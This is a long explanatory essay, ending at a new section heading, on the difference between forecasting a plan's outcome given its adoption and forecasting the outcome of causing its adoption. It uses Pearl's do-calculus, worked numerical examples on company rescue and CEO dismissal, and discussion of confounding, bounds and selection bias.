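# Forecasting what a plan will do: conditioning on its adoption versus causing its adoption

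## Two questions about the outcome of a plan

A forecast of what a plan will do can answer either of two questions. One is how things go in the cases where people adopt the plan, for whatever reason. The other is how things would go if someone deliberately put the plan into effect, whether or not the usual reasons for adopting it were present. Statisticians, economists, physicians and decision theorists all draw this distinction, mostly in their own terms. The two answers differ whenever adoption is a sign of something else that affects the result, such as a crisis or private information held by the people who decide.

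Firms that adopt a rescue plan, for example, fail more often than firms that do not, because firms in trouble are the ones that adopt it. In the European Union, a firm must be in financial difficulty even to apply for restructuring aid, the state money that keeps a failing firm going while it reorganises. Oxera's *Should aid be granted to firms in difficulty?* (2009) reports that the European Commission approved rescue and restructuring aid for 79 firms between 1995 and 2003. Nearly half of the cases involved manufacturers, and a third of those went bankrupt after receiving the money. This bankruptcy rate does not show that the aid was ineffective, because it does not show what would have happened to the same firms without it. The Commission had asked Oxera, an economics consultancy, for advice on that question.

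Later work addressed that second matter directly. Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of state aid on the survival and financial viability*, estimated that restructuring aid granted between 2000 and 2012 cut the hazard rate of market exit (the rate at which firms still in business drop out) by 58 to 68%, depending on the definition of survival. Nulsch (2014), in *Is subsidizing companies in difficulties an optimal policy?*, followed rescued companies for up to 15 years and found that the aid often only postponed their failure, though companies in difficulty that got no aid went bankrupt at an even higher rate.

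These results are compatible. Aided firms fail often, but on these estimates they would have failed more often without the aid. The estimates need some caution because governments did not choose which firms to aid at random. Oxera found some evidence that larger firms are more likely to survive distress. If governments also prefer to rescue large firms, comparing aided firms with other firms in difficulty will attribute some of the effect of size to the aid.

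There are two questions to ask about a rescue plan: what to expect on learning that a firm has adopted it, and what to expect if someone makes a firm adopt it. Learning of the adoption tells an outsider that the plan will now take effect and that the firm was probably in trouble beforehand. Making a firm adopt the plan also puts it into effect, but reveals nothing about the firm's earlier condition. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) makes the general point that an intervention alters only what lies downstream of it, whereas an observation also gives information about what happened upstream.

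### The terms

A *plan* here is a course of action with one or more steps, which may depend on what people observe along the way. One example is the British company voluntary arrangement, which Walton, Umfreville and Jacobs (2018) describe in *Company Voluntary Arrangements*. The directors of a company that cannot pay its debts usually propose the arrangement, and an insolvency practitioner gives an opinion on whether it has a reasonable prospect of being approved and implemented. The unsecured creditors then vote. If creditors holding at least 75% of the value of the claims voted are in favour, the arrangement binds the company and all its unsecured creditors, including those who voted against it. A supervisor oversees the company's promised payments, and the terms often provide for what happens if the payments stop.

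*Adoption* happens when someone decides on the plan and starts to carry it out, and the *adopter* is the person or body that decides. In a voluntary arrangement, the directors propose and the creditors can refuse, so the adopter is both groups together. An adopted plan may not be completed. Walton and colleagues report that directors often fail to make the changes their arrangement calls for, and a forecast conditional on adoption has to include those cases.

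The *outcome* is the event or quantity a forecaster is trying to predict, and it needs to be defined exactly. Of the 552 arrangements that companies in England and Wales began in 2013, 65% ended without achieving their intended aims, 18.5% ran to completion and the rest were still going when Walton and colleagues closed their survey in late 2017. They warn, however, that early termination does not always mean failure. Running the arrangement for its full term and still trading in five years are different outcomes, and a company's plan may achieve one without the other.

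A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given another. One writes P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, and defines it as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

that is, the share of the B-cases in which A also happens. If the 2013 arrangements are a fair guide to similar ones, then the probability that an arrangement will end short of its aims, given that a company has adopted it, is at least about 0.65. Nothing in this definition concerns why the companies adopted their arrangements or what the arrangements did for them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the same observation about medicine: the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases, however well one knows it, cannot settle whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

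To say more one needs a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A simple graph for company rescue has three variables and three arrows:

- distress → adoption
- distress → survival
- adoption → survival

Only the last arrow represents the plan's effect. The other two make distress a *confounder*, a factor that influences both whether someone adopts the plan and the outcome. *Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator*, a teaching text, gives a simpler example. People with yellow teeth have a higher rate of lung cancer because smoking causes both, and whitening their teeth would not reduce their risk. The last arrow is missing in this example, but the association remains.

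Pearl shows that a variable can be statistically related to both the plan and the outcome without being a confounder. Suppose that an arrangement reassures a company's suppliers, who resume deliveries, which keep the company alive. Deliveries are then associated with both adoption and survival, but they are part of how the plan works, and an analyst who corrected for them would remove some of the effect in question. To tell such a variable from a confounder, the analyst has to know which way causation runs. That knowledge may come from an experiment or from an understanding of the business, but it cannot come from a table of frequencies alone.

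Confounding can also make a plan look better than it is. In the 2013 data, only 20% of arrangements with a moratorium, a temporary halt on action by creditors, ended early. The moratorium may well help. But a company could get the form of moratorium meant for small companies only if the insolvency practitioner stated that it was likely to have enough funds to carry on its business in the meantime, and practitioners were reluctant to state this. Companies that passed this test were presumably sounder than most. There were also only about twenty companies with a moratorium, including those that got one through administration. The observed result may well exaggerate the benefit of a moratorium, whereas the observed failures after restructuring aid make the benefit of that aid look smaller.

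With these terms in place the two forecasts can have names. The *evidential forecast* is the probability of the outcome given that the plan is adopted:

P(outcome | adopted).

It treats adoption as evidence, and takes in everything that adoption is a sign of. The *causal forecast* is the probability of the outcome if the plan is made to be adopted:

P(outcome | do(adopted)).

The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. He explains the expression as the probability that the outcome would occur if someone enforced the treatment uniformly over the whole population, and says randomized controlled experiments normally measure this. The two forecasts agree if only the plan's own effects link adoption to the outcome. Otherwise they generally differ, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that the gap can in principle be arbitrarily large.

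The causal forecast is easily confused with another question, which is whether a particular firm that received aid and survived would have failed without it. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining. The evidential forecast belongs to seeing, the causal forecast to doing, and this question about a single known history to imagining.

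### Who needs which forecast

When an insurer covers a supplier against its customers' bankruptcy and learns that one customer has entered a voluntary arrangement, it wants the evidential forecast. The insurer has no direct interest in whether the arrangement makes bankruptcy more or less likely. The premium has to match the risk, and the arrangement is informative about the risk either way. The professional rules for American actuaries reflect this. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) requires the characteristics an insurer uses to sort its customers to bear some relation to expected outcomes, but says the actuary need not establish cause and effect. A draft revision, *Risk Classification*, which the board approved for comment in September 2023, calls for a rational explanation of the relationship but still does not require the actuary to show that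 it is causal.

The 2005 standard adds that the characteristic should rest on facts that people cannot easily manipulate. An insurer who relies on correlation has reason to want this. If customers could acquire a favourable characteristic at will, and did so to get the lower premium, it would stop being a sign of whatever had made it favourable. Similarly, the evidential forecast is good as long as people keep adopting a plan for the reasons they had when the records were made.

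An investor watching from outside is in the insurer's position, and so are many people who have decisions of their own to make. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is. They argue that many policy decisions are like the umbrella decision, and that economists have neglected them by focusing on causal effects.

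Someone choosing whether to adopt a plan is usually in the position of the official with the rain dance. The directors of a struggling company already know how badly it is doing. They can gain nothing from a forecast that is gloomy because companies in arrangements tend to be struggling. They want to compare what would happen if they proposed the arrangement with what would happen if they did not, for a company in their condition, and that is a comparison of causal forecasts. (Whether a decision maker should always want the causal forecast is a matter of long dispute among philosophers, and there are cases in which the answer is far from obvious.)

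The same person can need to answer both questions. Suppose a company's directors propose an arrangement with its creditors, including a supplier with unpaid invoices. The proposal is probably bad news about the company's finances, and the supplier should take that into account when deciding how much of the debt to write off in its accounts. But the company is in the same trouble whichever way the vote goes, so the supplier should set that news aside when voting and consider what approval would change.

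### Three forecasters who can mix them up

The most familiar case is an analyst with past records. The records show who adopted the plan and what happened to them, so the evidential forecast is the easiest one to make, and a careless analyst can easily present it as the effect of the plan. More data will not correct this mistake. Pearl points out that a statistician's prior guesses about ordinary quantities matter less as the sample grows, while causal assumptions matter just as much however large the sample is.

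A prediction market can go wrong in the same way even when its traders are careful. A *conditional prediction market* refunds all bets unless a stated condition, such as adoption of a plan, is met. Suppose a contract pays out if a company is still in business in two years, with a refund if the company does not adopt a rescue plan. Traders gain or lose money only if the company adopts the plan, so they have good reason to consider what sort of company adopts one. The resulting price may be an excellent evidential forecast, but the company's board may read it as advice about whether to adopt the plan.

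The third forecaster is an AI system that proposes plans for people to carry out. It may have learned which events tend to follow which from records and texts about people who had their own reasons for acting as they did, which puts it in much the same position as the analyst. *PROPHET* (2025), a benchmark for predicting future events, distinguishes the probability of an event when one passively observes a condition from its probability when one actively sets that condition. It adds that predicting the effects of actions requires the second probability, which one cannot compute directly from passively collected data.

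Confusing the two questions matters more for an AI planner than for a forecaster who only reports forecasts, because the planner recommends the plan with the best forecast, so an error in the forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose a failing company asks such a system whether to propose an arrangement or carry on as before, and the system compares evidential forecasts based on all companies. Carrying on will look much safer because most companies that carry on are healthy, and the system will advise against a plan that might have saved the company. Ranking plans also tends to favor those whose forecasts are too high. A plan adopted mostly by well-run companies will have such a forecast, which makes it more likely to rank first. If many companies follow the advice, the mix of companies adopting each plan changes, and the old records become a poor guide even for evidential forecasts. *Bridging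 prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post on work of this kind, describes a paper which holds that bringing a predictive system into decisions about people is itself a change of policy. On this view, accuracy on past cases is not enough, and the system should be judged by whether people fare better under it than they would if officials decided without it.

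## How the do-operator separates the two forecasts

To calculate a causal forecast, a forecaster has to know what changes and what stays the same when a firm is made to adopt the plan. The do-operator specifies this by altering a model of how adoption and its consequences normally come about.

The model in question is a *structural causal model*. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds one from four parts: background factors that the modeller leaves unexplained, the variables of interest, a function for each of those variables that fixes its value from its direct causes and the background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. A simple model of company rescue needs three functions:

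- crisis = f₁(u₁)
- adoption = f₂(crisis, u₂)
- survival = f₃(crisis, adoption, u₃)

The u terms are the background factors, which supply all the randomness in the model and which the modeller assumes are independent. Suppose that u₂ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that represents whatever makes one board readier to act than another. A board adopts the plan if u₂ is below 0.8 when its firm is in crisis, or below 0.1 otherwise, so the probabilities of adoption are 0.8 and 0.1.

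The expression do(adopted) means replacing the second equation in this list with "adoption = yes" and keeping the other two. In the causal graph, this means deleting every arrow into adoption (here, only the arrow from crisis) and fixing the value of adoption. The causal forecast is the probability of survival in the altered model. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with first representing an intervention by wiping out equations.

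Deleting the arrow blocks inferences that would be sound if one had only learned of the adoption. Galles and Pearl's *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (1995) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither. Both can expect the pavement to be wet.

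### The same survival rates with different weights

Since the background factors are independent and no variable is an indirect cause of itself, the probability of any combination of values is a product. It has one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes. With c for the firm's condition (crisis or no crisis), a for the board's choice and y for survival,

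P(c, a, y) = P(c) P(a | c) P(y | a, c).

The middle factor describes how boards decide. An intervention overrides their decision, so this factor drops out and leaves the *truncated factorisation*:

P(c, y | do(a)) = P(c) P(y | a, c).

In the discussion printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, A. P. Dawid observes that the effect of an intervention depends only on the conditional probabilities, which are far easier to estimate than the underlying functions.

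Summing over the two possible conditions of the firm gives the causal forecast:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c).

This is *back-door adjustment*. The evidential forecast has almost the same form:

P(y | a) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c | a).

Both formulas average the same two survival rates, one for firms in crisis and one for the rest. The causal forecast weights the rates by how common crises are among all firms, and the evidential forecast weights them by how common they are among firms that chose a. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) similarly write that conditioning restricts attention to the sub-population where the variable happened to take the value, while an intervention concerns the whole population.

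Suppose a firm is in crisis with probability 0.4 and boards adopt the plan at the rates above. Firms in crisis survive with probability 0.5 with the plan and 0.3 without it. Other firms survive with probability 0.95 with the plan and 0.9 without it. A thousand such firms would divide as follows.

| Firm's condition | Board's choice | Firms | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Adopts | 320 | 160 | 0.50 |
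| Crisis | Does not adopt | 80 | 24 | 0.30 |
| No crisis | Adopts | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| No crisis | Does not adopt | 540 | 486 | 0.90 |

Of the 380 firms that adopt the plan 217 survive, so the evidential forecast is 0.57. Of the 620 that do not adopt it 510 survive, a rate of 0.82. On these figures the plan looks harmful by 25 percentage points. The causal forecasts are

P(survival | do(adopted)) = 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.77,

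P(survival | do(not adopted)) = 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.66.

The plan therefore adds 11 points, the weighted average of 20 for a firm in crisis and 5 for any other firm.

Another way to reach 0.77 shows more plainly what the adjustment does. Dropping a factor from a product is the same as dividing by it, so one can divide the number of surviving adopters in each group by the probability that firms in that group adopt. The 160 survivors in crisis then count as 160/0.8 = 200. The 57 survivors not in crisis count as 57/0.1 = 570, each standing for ten because only one in ten firms not in crisis adopts the plan. The total is 770 in a thousand.

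The evidential forecast for adopters is lower than the causal forecast by 0.20, and the whole of that gap comes from the weight on crisis. Crises affect 40% of all firms but 320 of the 380 adopters, or 84%. With a single yes-or-no confounder the gap is exactly the shift in weight multiplied by the difference that a crisis makes to firms with the plan:

P(y | a) − P(y | do(a)) = (0.84 − 0.40) × (0.50 − 0.95) = −0.20.

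Among firms without the plan, the weight on crisis falls instead, from 0.40 to 0.13, so the evidential forecast is too high by 0.16. Together the two errors total 36 points, which turns a benefit of 11 points into an apparent harm of 25.

This kind of reversal, in which a plan helps every group yet looks harmful overall, is called Simpson's paradox. Pearl traces it to papers of 1899 and 1903 and argues that it is striking only because people read the figures causally. It is not odd as a statement about proportions. A firm's directors would find it alarming only if they took the overall comparison as advice on whether to adopt the plan.

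### When the gap closes

The product above is zero if either factor is zero, meaning that boards are no more likely to adopt the plan in a crisis than at other times, or that firms with the plan survive equally often whether or not they are in crisis. The second might happen if the plan came with a state guarantee that would keep any firm alive. In that case, the forecast for firms without the plan would still be wrong, because a crisis would still affect their survival.

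In larger graphs, an analyst looks for back-door paths. A *path* is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A *back-door path* from adoption to survival is one that begins with an arrow into adoption, such as adoption ← crisis → survival. These paths carry association that the plan did not produce. Pearl's *back-door criterion* allows the analyst to adjust for any set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes no variable that adoption affects. If every back-door path is already blocked without adjustment, the two forecasts are equal.

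Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it, but holding fixed a variable with two arrows pointing into it opens a path that was blocked. Pearl gives the example of two coins tossed independently. Once someone reports that at least one came up tails, heads on the first implies tails on the second. Similarly, suppose that auditors issue a warning if a firm's directors are very cautious or if its market is weak, that cautious directors adopt plans more often, and that weak markets ruin firms. If only the plan itself links adoption to survival, the raw comparison of adopters with other firms is correct. Adjusting for the auditors' warning will bias that comparison, because among firms with a warning, those with bold directors are mostly in weak markets. It is therefore unsafe to adjust for every available variable.

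Adjusting for the direct causes of adoption is always enough, if the analyst can measure them. Pearl proves this for any model of the kind described, however complicated the rest of the graph. An analyst who has measured everything boards respond to can ignore the other things that affect survival.

For the same reason, a well-informed forecaster may face no gap at all. Someone who knows that a firm is in crisis will put its chance of survival with the plan at 0.50 whether the board chose the plan or an outsider imposed it. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, remarks that, given a variable's value and its direct causes, it is "superfluous" to find out whether the value came from an intervention. The *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", turns this into a general test. With w for what the forecaster already knows, rule 2 allows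 the exchange

P(y | do(a), w) = P(y | a, w)

whenever survival and adoption are independent given w in the graph that remains after one deletes the arrows out of adoption. (The full rule also covers cases where other interventions are in force.) Deleting those arrows removes the plan's own effects and keeps the back-door paths, so the requirement is that w should block all of them.

The proof is easiest to follow if we add a switch to the graph, with an arrow from the switch to adoption. When the switch is idle, the board decides as usual, and each of the other positions forces a particular decision. The evidential forecast is then the probability of survival given adoption with the switch idle, and the causal forecast is the probability of survival given that the switch is set to "adopt". If w blocks every back-door path, then once we know w and know that the firm has adopted the plan,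 the switch's position gives no further information about survival. The two forecasts given w are therefore equal. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses such switches to derive all three rules by ordinary reasoning about conditional independence. This approach expresses "do" in ordinary probability by including the intervention as a variable in the model.

The forecaster does not need to know everything about the board. The chairman's temperament, for example, can stay unknown if it affects the decision but has no other bearing on the firm's survival, because it then opens no back-door path. Private sales figures can open one, since they may move the board to adopt the plan and also indicate how the firm will do. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache and decides to take an aspirin. Her decision gives an analyst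 some indirect information about her health, so the analyst can no longer treat her as similar to the people in an experiment, for whom no such information was available.

If a coin toss decides whether each firm adopts the plan, the two forecasts agree, even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the firm. No arrow then runs from crisis to adoption, so 40% of adopters are in crisis, the same share as among all firms, and adopters survive at a rate of 0.77. Raghavan and Bareinboim explain in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* that a randomising device removes confounding by design, including confounding by unmeasured attributes.

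### When the records omit the crisis

Records often show which firms adopted a plan and which survived, but not which were in crisis. Galles and Pearl describe a similar problem for a newcomer taking over from the expert operator of a production plant. The newcomer has watched the expert for a long time and knows which dials the expert consults before acting, but could not see the readings on some of them. When the plant responds well, the newcomer cannot be sure whether the expert's action caused the response or the conditions that prompted the action did.

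In this position the records alone can only put bounds on the causal forecast. Imagine that every firm had to adopt the plan. The 38% that adopt it anyway would fare as they did before, and their survivors make up 0.217 of all firms. Nobody has observed how the other 62% would do with the plan. At worst they would all fail and at best they would all survive, so

0.217 ≤ P(survival | do(adopted)) ≤ 0.217 + 0.62 = 0.837.

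*Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* (2021) derives bounds of this kind for variables with any number of values, and credits the yes-or-no case to Manski and Nagin (1998). The range contains both the true figure of 0.77 and the misleading 0.57. By the same argument, survival without the plan lies between 0.51 and 0.89, so the plan's effect could be anything from a loss of 67 points to a gain of 33. When the plan and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the range for the effect is always 100 points wide and always contains zero. Records that omit the confounder therefore cannot show whether the plan helps, however many firms they cover, unless the analyst adds a further assumption.

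Partial knowledge of the confounder may add little. *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (2021) covers the case where an analyst knows how common the confounder is but not how it combines with action and outcome. For the rescue plan, knowing that 40% of firms are in crisis narrows the range only to between 0.23 and 0.83. The records don't rule out that almost all adopters were in crisis, in which case they contain almost no information about what the plan does for the other 60% of firms. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) instead assumes an upper limit on the confounder's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. This works when the confounder is nearly the same for everyone. A crisis that affects 40% of firms has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and in this example the method narrows the range only when the limit is below about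 0.38 bits.

Sometimes a variable on the path from adoption to survival makes up for the missing confounder. Suppose that a plan saves firms only by persuading suppliers to resume deliveries, and that a crisis affects deliveries only by way of the plan. The analyst can then estimate how adoption changes deliveries, estimate how deliveries change survival among firms that made the same choice, and combine the two. With z for deliveries and a′ running over both choices, Pearl's *front-door* formula is

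P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | a) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, z) P(a′).

The formula is correct, but its conditions are hard to meet. Suppliers who hear that a customer is in trouble may stop deliveries no matter what its board decides, and that alone would invalidate the calculation. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, two statisticians who discussed Pearl's 1995 paper, thought one could probably assume such conditions with any confidence only in exceptional situations.

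Pearl derives the front-door formula and others like it by applying the rules of the do-calculus one after another. Rule 1 adds or removes an observation, and rule 3 adds or removes an intervention. In 1995 he left open whether the three rules were enough to derive every causal forecast that a graph and a set of records can determine. Two groups of researchers proved in 2006 that they are, and *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) states that, as a consequence, no method can turn a causal query into an observational one where the rules fail to do so. This holds for methods that use only the graph and the records. An analyst who also assumes, for instance, that effects are linear can sometimes derive a forecast that the rules cannot.

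### The assumptions, and where the graph comes from

To get 0.77 from the table, an analyst has to assume that nothing except crisis influences both adoption and survival. Cox and Wermuth wrote that doubt about such assumptions made epidemiologists so cautious in distinguishing risk factors from causal effects, and they thought the caution wise. In this case, the analyst can't test the assumption against the records. Pearl notes that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, and that together they often have testable consequences. But the rescue graph leaves out only an unseen common cause. It has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so any table of frequencies for them would fit it.

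The calculation also requires that forcing adoption leave the rest of the model unchanged. Firms in crisis survive at a rate of 0.50 when their own boards choose the plan, and the formula applies that rate to firms whose boards would have refused. If unwilling directors carry out the plan badly, their firms' survival rate will be lower. Cox and Wermuth raised a related difficulty with a medical example. Someone who "sets" a patient's diastolic blood pressure must presumably set the systolic pressure as well, and it is unclear what then happens to the many biochemical variables connected with both. They were not convinced that Pearl's account resolved this.

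Finally, each group must contain some firms that adopted the plan and some that did not. If no healthy firms had adopted it, we would have no survival rate for healthy adopters, which is 0.95 here. That rate comes from only 60 of the thousand firms but receives 60% of the weight. Pearl's derivations assume a sample large enough that chance variation does not matter, but a real forecast would need a margin of error.

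A more basic objection is that the records alone do not supply the graph. For the same thousand firms, one arrow could be reversed so that adoption causes crisis, perhaps because news of a rescue plan frightens customers away. A model with this arrow can reproduce every number in the table, but crisis is now an effect of the plan and no longer a confounder. No back-door path remains, so the causal forecasts equal the evidential ones, and in this model the plan lowers survival from 0.82 to 0.57. Kaddour and colleagues make the general point with the sprinkler graph, where one can reverse arrows so that a slippery pavement seems to cause rain, without changing any of the independencies that data could test. Some methods search for graphs in data, but according to Pearl they too depend on the causal assumption that the independencies in the data reflect the structure of the graph and are not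 coincidences of its parameter values.

Dawid welcomed the clarity of Pearl's approach but thought Pearl said so little about the choice of model that he risked seeming to treat it as unimportant. Dawid wrote that finding out how interventions affect a system, and what remains unchanged, would typically be a major scientific undertaking. Pearl concedes in the paper that his results rest on assumptions that observational studies usually cannot test. He argues that any causal conclusion from such studies needs assumptions like these, and that a graph makes them explicit enough to examine one at a time. How much this helps depends on the assumption. A firm's accounts may well show whether the crisis came before or after the plan. It is much harder to establish whether boards acted on something that nobody wrote down, and the usual remedy is to ask them or run an experiment.

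## Why adoption carries information about the outcome

Before asking a board why it acted, or running an experiment, an analyst can often work out which way adoption will bend a forecast. One formula covers every case. Let Y₁ be how a firm would fare with the plan, whether or not it actually adopts it, and let A be 1 for firms that adopt the plan and 0 for firms that do not. The causal forecast is the average of Y₁ over all firms, and the evidential forecast is its average over adopters only. If we average the product A × Y₁ over all firms, the non-adopters contribute nothing, so the result is the evidential forecast multiplied by P(adopted). Subtracting the causal forecast multiplied by P(adopted) leaves the covariance of Y₁ and A. Therefore

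P(outcome | adopted) − P(outcome | do(adopted)) = Cov(Y₁, A) / P(adopted).

The covariance is positive if adopters would do better with the plan than other firms would, and negative if they would do worse. It is negative in the rescue example, which is why the evidential forecast was 0.20 too low. The same formula works for quantities such as share prices, with averages in place of probabilities.

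The formula holds whatever makes adopters different, but an analyst still needs to know the reason because it determines the sign of the gap and where to look for evidence of it. Adopters differ for five main reasons.

### Circumstances and private information

The simplest reason is that the circumstances that prompt adoption also affect the outcome. The graph is the same as for the rescue plan, where the crisis made a useful remedy look harmful. Expansion plans can look more effective than they are, because firms build new factories when their order books are full. To test for this, an analyst can compare adopters with everyone else on something measured before the plan could have had any effect, such as the previous year's profits. If the groups already differed, some of the later difference probably has the same source. Finding no difference in profits is less informative, since the groups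 may differ in something nobody measured.

Sometimes the adopter knows about the circumstance and the forecaster does not. The graph has the same shape, with a hidden circumstance that affects both adoption and outcome. But the adopter now uses this knowledge to pick the option that will turn out better, which can reverse the advice an outsider would draw from the forecasts.

The economist Robin Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, illustrate this with a diagram about a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. He explains the diagram more fully in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The horizontal axis is the value of the company's stock if the board dismisses the chief executive, and the vertical axis is its value if the board keeps him. Outsiders know only that the true pair of values is a point inside an oval, with every point equally likely.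 The centre of the oval is their best estimate of the two values, and Hanson places it where the stock is worth more if the board dismisses him.

The board, however, knows the exact point and decides accordingly. To forecast the stock given a dismissal, outsiders must therefore average the horizontal values over only those points where the board would dismiss him. Their forecast given that he stays is the average of the vertical values over the remaining points. Hanson plots these two averages as an "apparent center", which falls in the region where keeping him is better.

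Suppose the chief executive is negotiating a large contract, and only the board knows whether he will get it.

| What the board knows | Probability | Stock if dismissed | Stock if kept | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | Dismiss |
| Contract | 0.4 | 140 | 150 | Keep |

Given what outsiders know, the stock would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116 on average if someone forced the board to dismiss him, and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 108 if someone forced it to keep him, so dismissal is better by 8. But when the board decides for itself, outsiders can infer from a dismissal that there is no contract, and from a decision to keep him that there is one. Their forecast is therefore 100 if he is dismissed and 150 if he is kept, which makes keeping him look better by 50.

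A forecast conditional on a well-informed choice can be too high or too low, depending on whether the information that favours the chosen option is good or bad news in general. The forecast given that the board keeps him is 42 too high, because the board keeps him only when that suits the company. The board also dismisses him only when that suits the company, but the forecast given dismissal is 16 too low, because the news that makes dismissal the better option is bad for the company whatever the board does.

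Hanson designed his diagram as a worst case. He let the board know the exact point, and he chose the correlation between the two values that made the problem worst. If the board knows nothing that outsiders don't, the true and apparent centres coincide. He also draws ovals of many other shapes, for most of which the advice is right, and concludes that the problem is rare overall. His conclusion seems fair for the shapes he drew, but nobody knows how often real boards face choices with the shapes that cause the problem. An outsider can test for the problem in a given case by getting forecasts for both options, before the decision, from people who have seen what the board has seen. If those forecasts agree with the outsiders' own, outsiders will learn little from the announcement.

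### Character, expectation and surprise

A decision can also reveal what sort of person made it, and so what else that person is likely to do. The adopter's character influences both the adoption and the later acts that affect the outcome. The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a company with a terrible chief executive who is hard to dismiss. A billionaire has just bought the company, and there are rumours that he hates the chief executive and plans to run the company into the ground out of spite. A dismissal would make the rumours more believable. The forecast of the stock price given a dismissal may therefore be low, even though the dismissal would itself help the company.

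The same could happen at Tesla. Suppose Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive, and a successor would raise the share price a little. Suppose also that the chair of Tesla's board might hate him. If she dismissed him, that would be evidence that she does, and if she hates him, she might also damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. Tesla's expected share price could then be lower given his dismissal, even though dismissing him would raise it.

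Dynomight's other example comes from a real market, though one that used points instead of money. In 2022, traders bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine. The price was 18%. Two other prices put the chance of a launch at 6% and the chance of a declaration at 5%, and Dynomight used them to work out the chance of a launch if NATO made no declaration. The chance of both a declaration and a launch was 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. That left 0.06 − 0.009 = 0.051 for a launch without a declaration, and dividing by the 0.95 chance of no declaration gives 5.4%.

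A launch was therefore more than three times as likely given a no-fly zone. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation is probably right: NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the conflict would escalate. But declaring a no-fly zone might also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and more likely to send tanks as well.

The leaders' character could in principle account for all of the difference. Suppose there was a 7% chance that the leaders were aggressive, and that aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone 65% of the time and cautious leaders 0.7% of the time. Suppose also that the risk of a launch was 20% under aggressive leaders and 5% under cautious ones, with or without a no-fly zone. The risk of a launch would then be 18% if a no-fly zone was declared and 5.4% if it wasn't, the same as the market's figures, even though the no-fly zone has no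 effect in this model.

When adopting a plan reveals the character of the person who adopts it, the forecast also reflects the results of other things such a person would do. This makes plans that appeal to reckless people look worse than they are, and plans that appeal to careful people look better. Forecasters can help correct for this by asking which later acts would still happen if someone blocked the plan. If NATO's leaders would send tanks anyway, the danger from the tanks is no reason against the no-fly zone, but if they would send tanks only to support it, that danger is part of the plan's effect and belongs in the causal forecast.

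People may also adopt a plan because of the outcome itself. Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions but that voters believe in. Emissions rise, frightening changes in the climate follow, voters demand the treaty, and it becomes law. Its adoption is then a sign that emissions have risen, and a forecaster could mistake it for the cause. Forecasters can rule out this kind of reverse causation by fixing the order of events. For example, if they forecast a company's stock price in two years given that the board dismisses the chief executive within the next month, the later price cannot have caused the dismissal.

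However, an expectation of that price can lead to adoption. Directors who see signs of two bad years ahead may dismiss the chief executive at once. The arrows then run from the signs to the expectation to adoption, and from the signs to the later price. Dynomight makes a similar point about elections. If war already seems to be coming, voters may turn to one candidate because of it, so a forecast of war given that candidate's victory will be high even if the other candidate is no safer. In general, plans meant to avert a bad outcome look harmful, and plans meant to exploit a good one look more useful than they are. The analyst should first check whether adoption came before the outcome. If it did, the analyst should then find out what the people involved expected beforehand, and compare adopters only with non-adopters who expected the same.

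The last of the five reasons applies to plans that hardly anyone in the adopter's position would adopt. If we learn that such a plan has gone ahead, the likeliest explanation may be that something strange has happened. Suppose there is one chance in 200 that a seemingly sound firm is hiding a serious fraud. If it is, the board will propose a rescue plan half the time, and if it is not, the board will do so one time in a thousand. The probability of fraud given a proposal is then

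(0.005 × 0.5) / (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.001) = 0.72.

Learning of the proposal raises the probability of fraud from 0.5% to 72%, so the forecast for the firm becomes mostly a forecast about frauds. In the graph, the strange event is another common cause of adoption and outcome. It differs from the others because adoption is rare, so dividing by P(adopted) in the formula at the start turns even a tiny covariance into a large gap. An AI model that reasons about something it would almost never do can make the same kind of inference.

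The direction is hard to predict here because it depends on which strange event best explains the adoption. A forecaster should first estimate the chance of adoption and, if it is very low, list the ways adoption could happen and check how much of the forecast depends on them. One decision can easily involve several of the five reasons at once. For example, a no-fly zone had only a 5% chance on the market's figures, so a declaration might also have meant that the war had taken an unforeseen turn.

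### Patients who took their placebo

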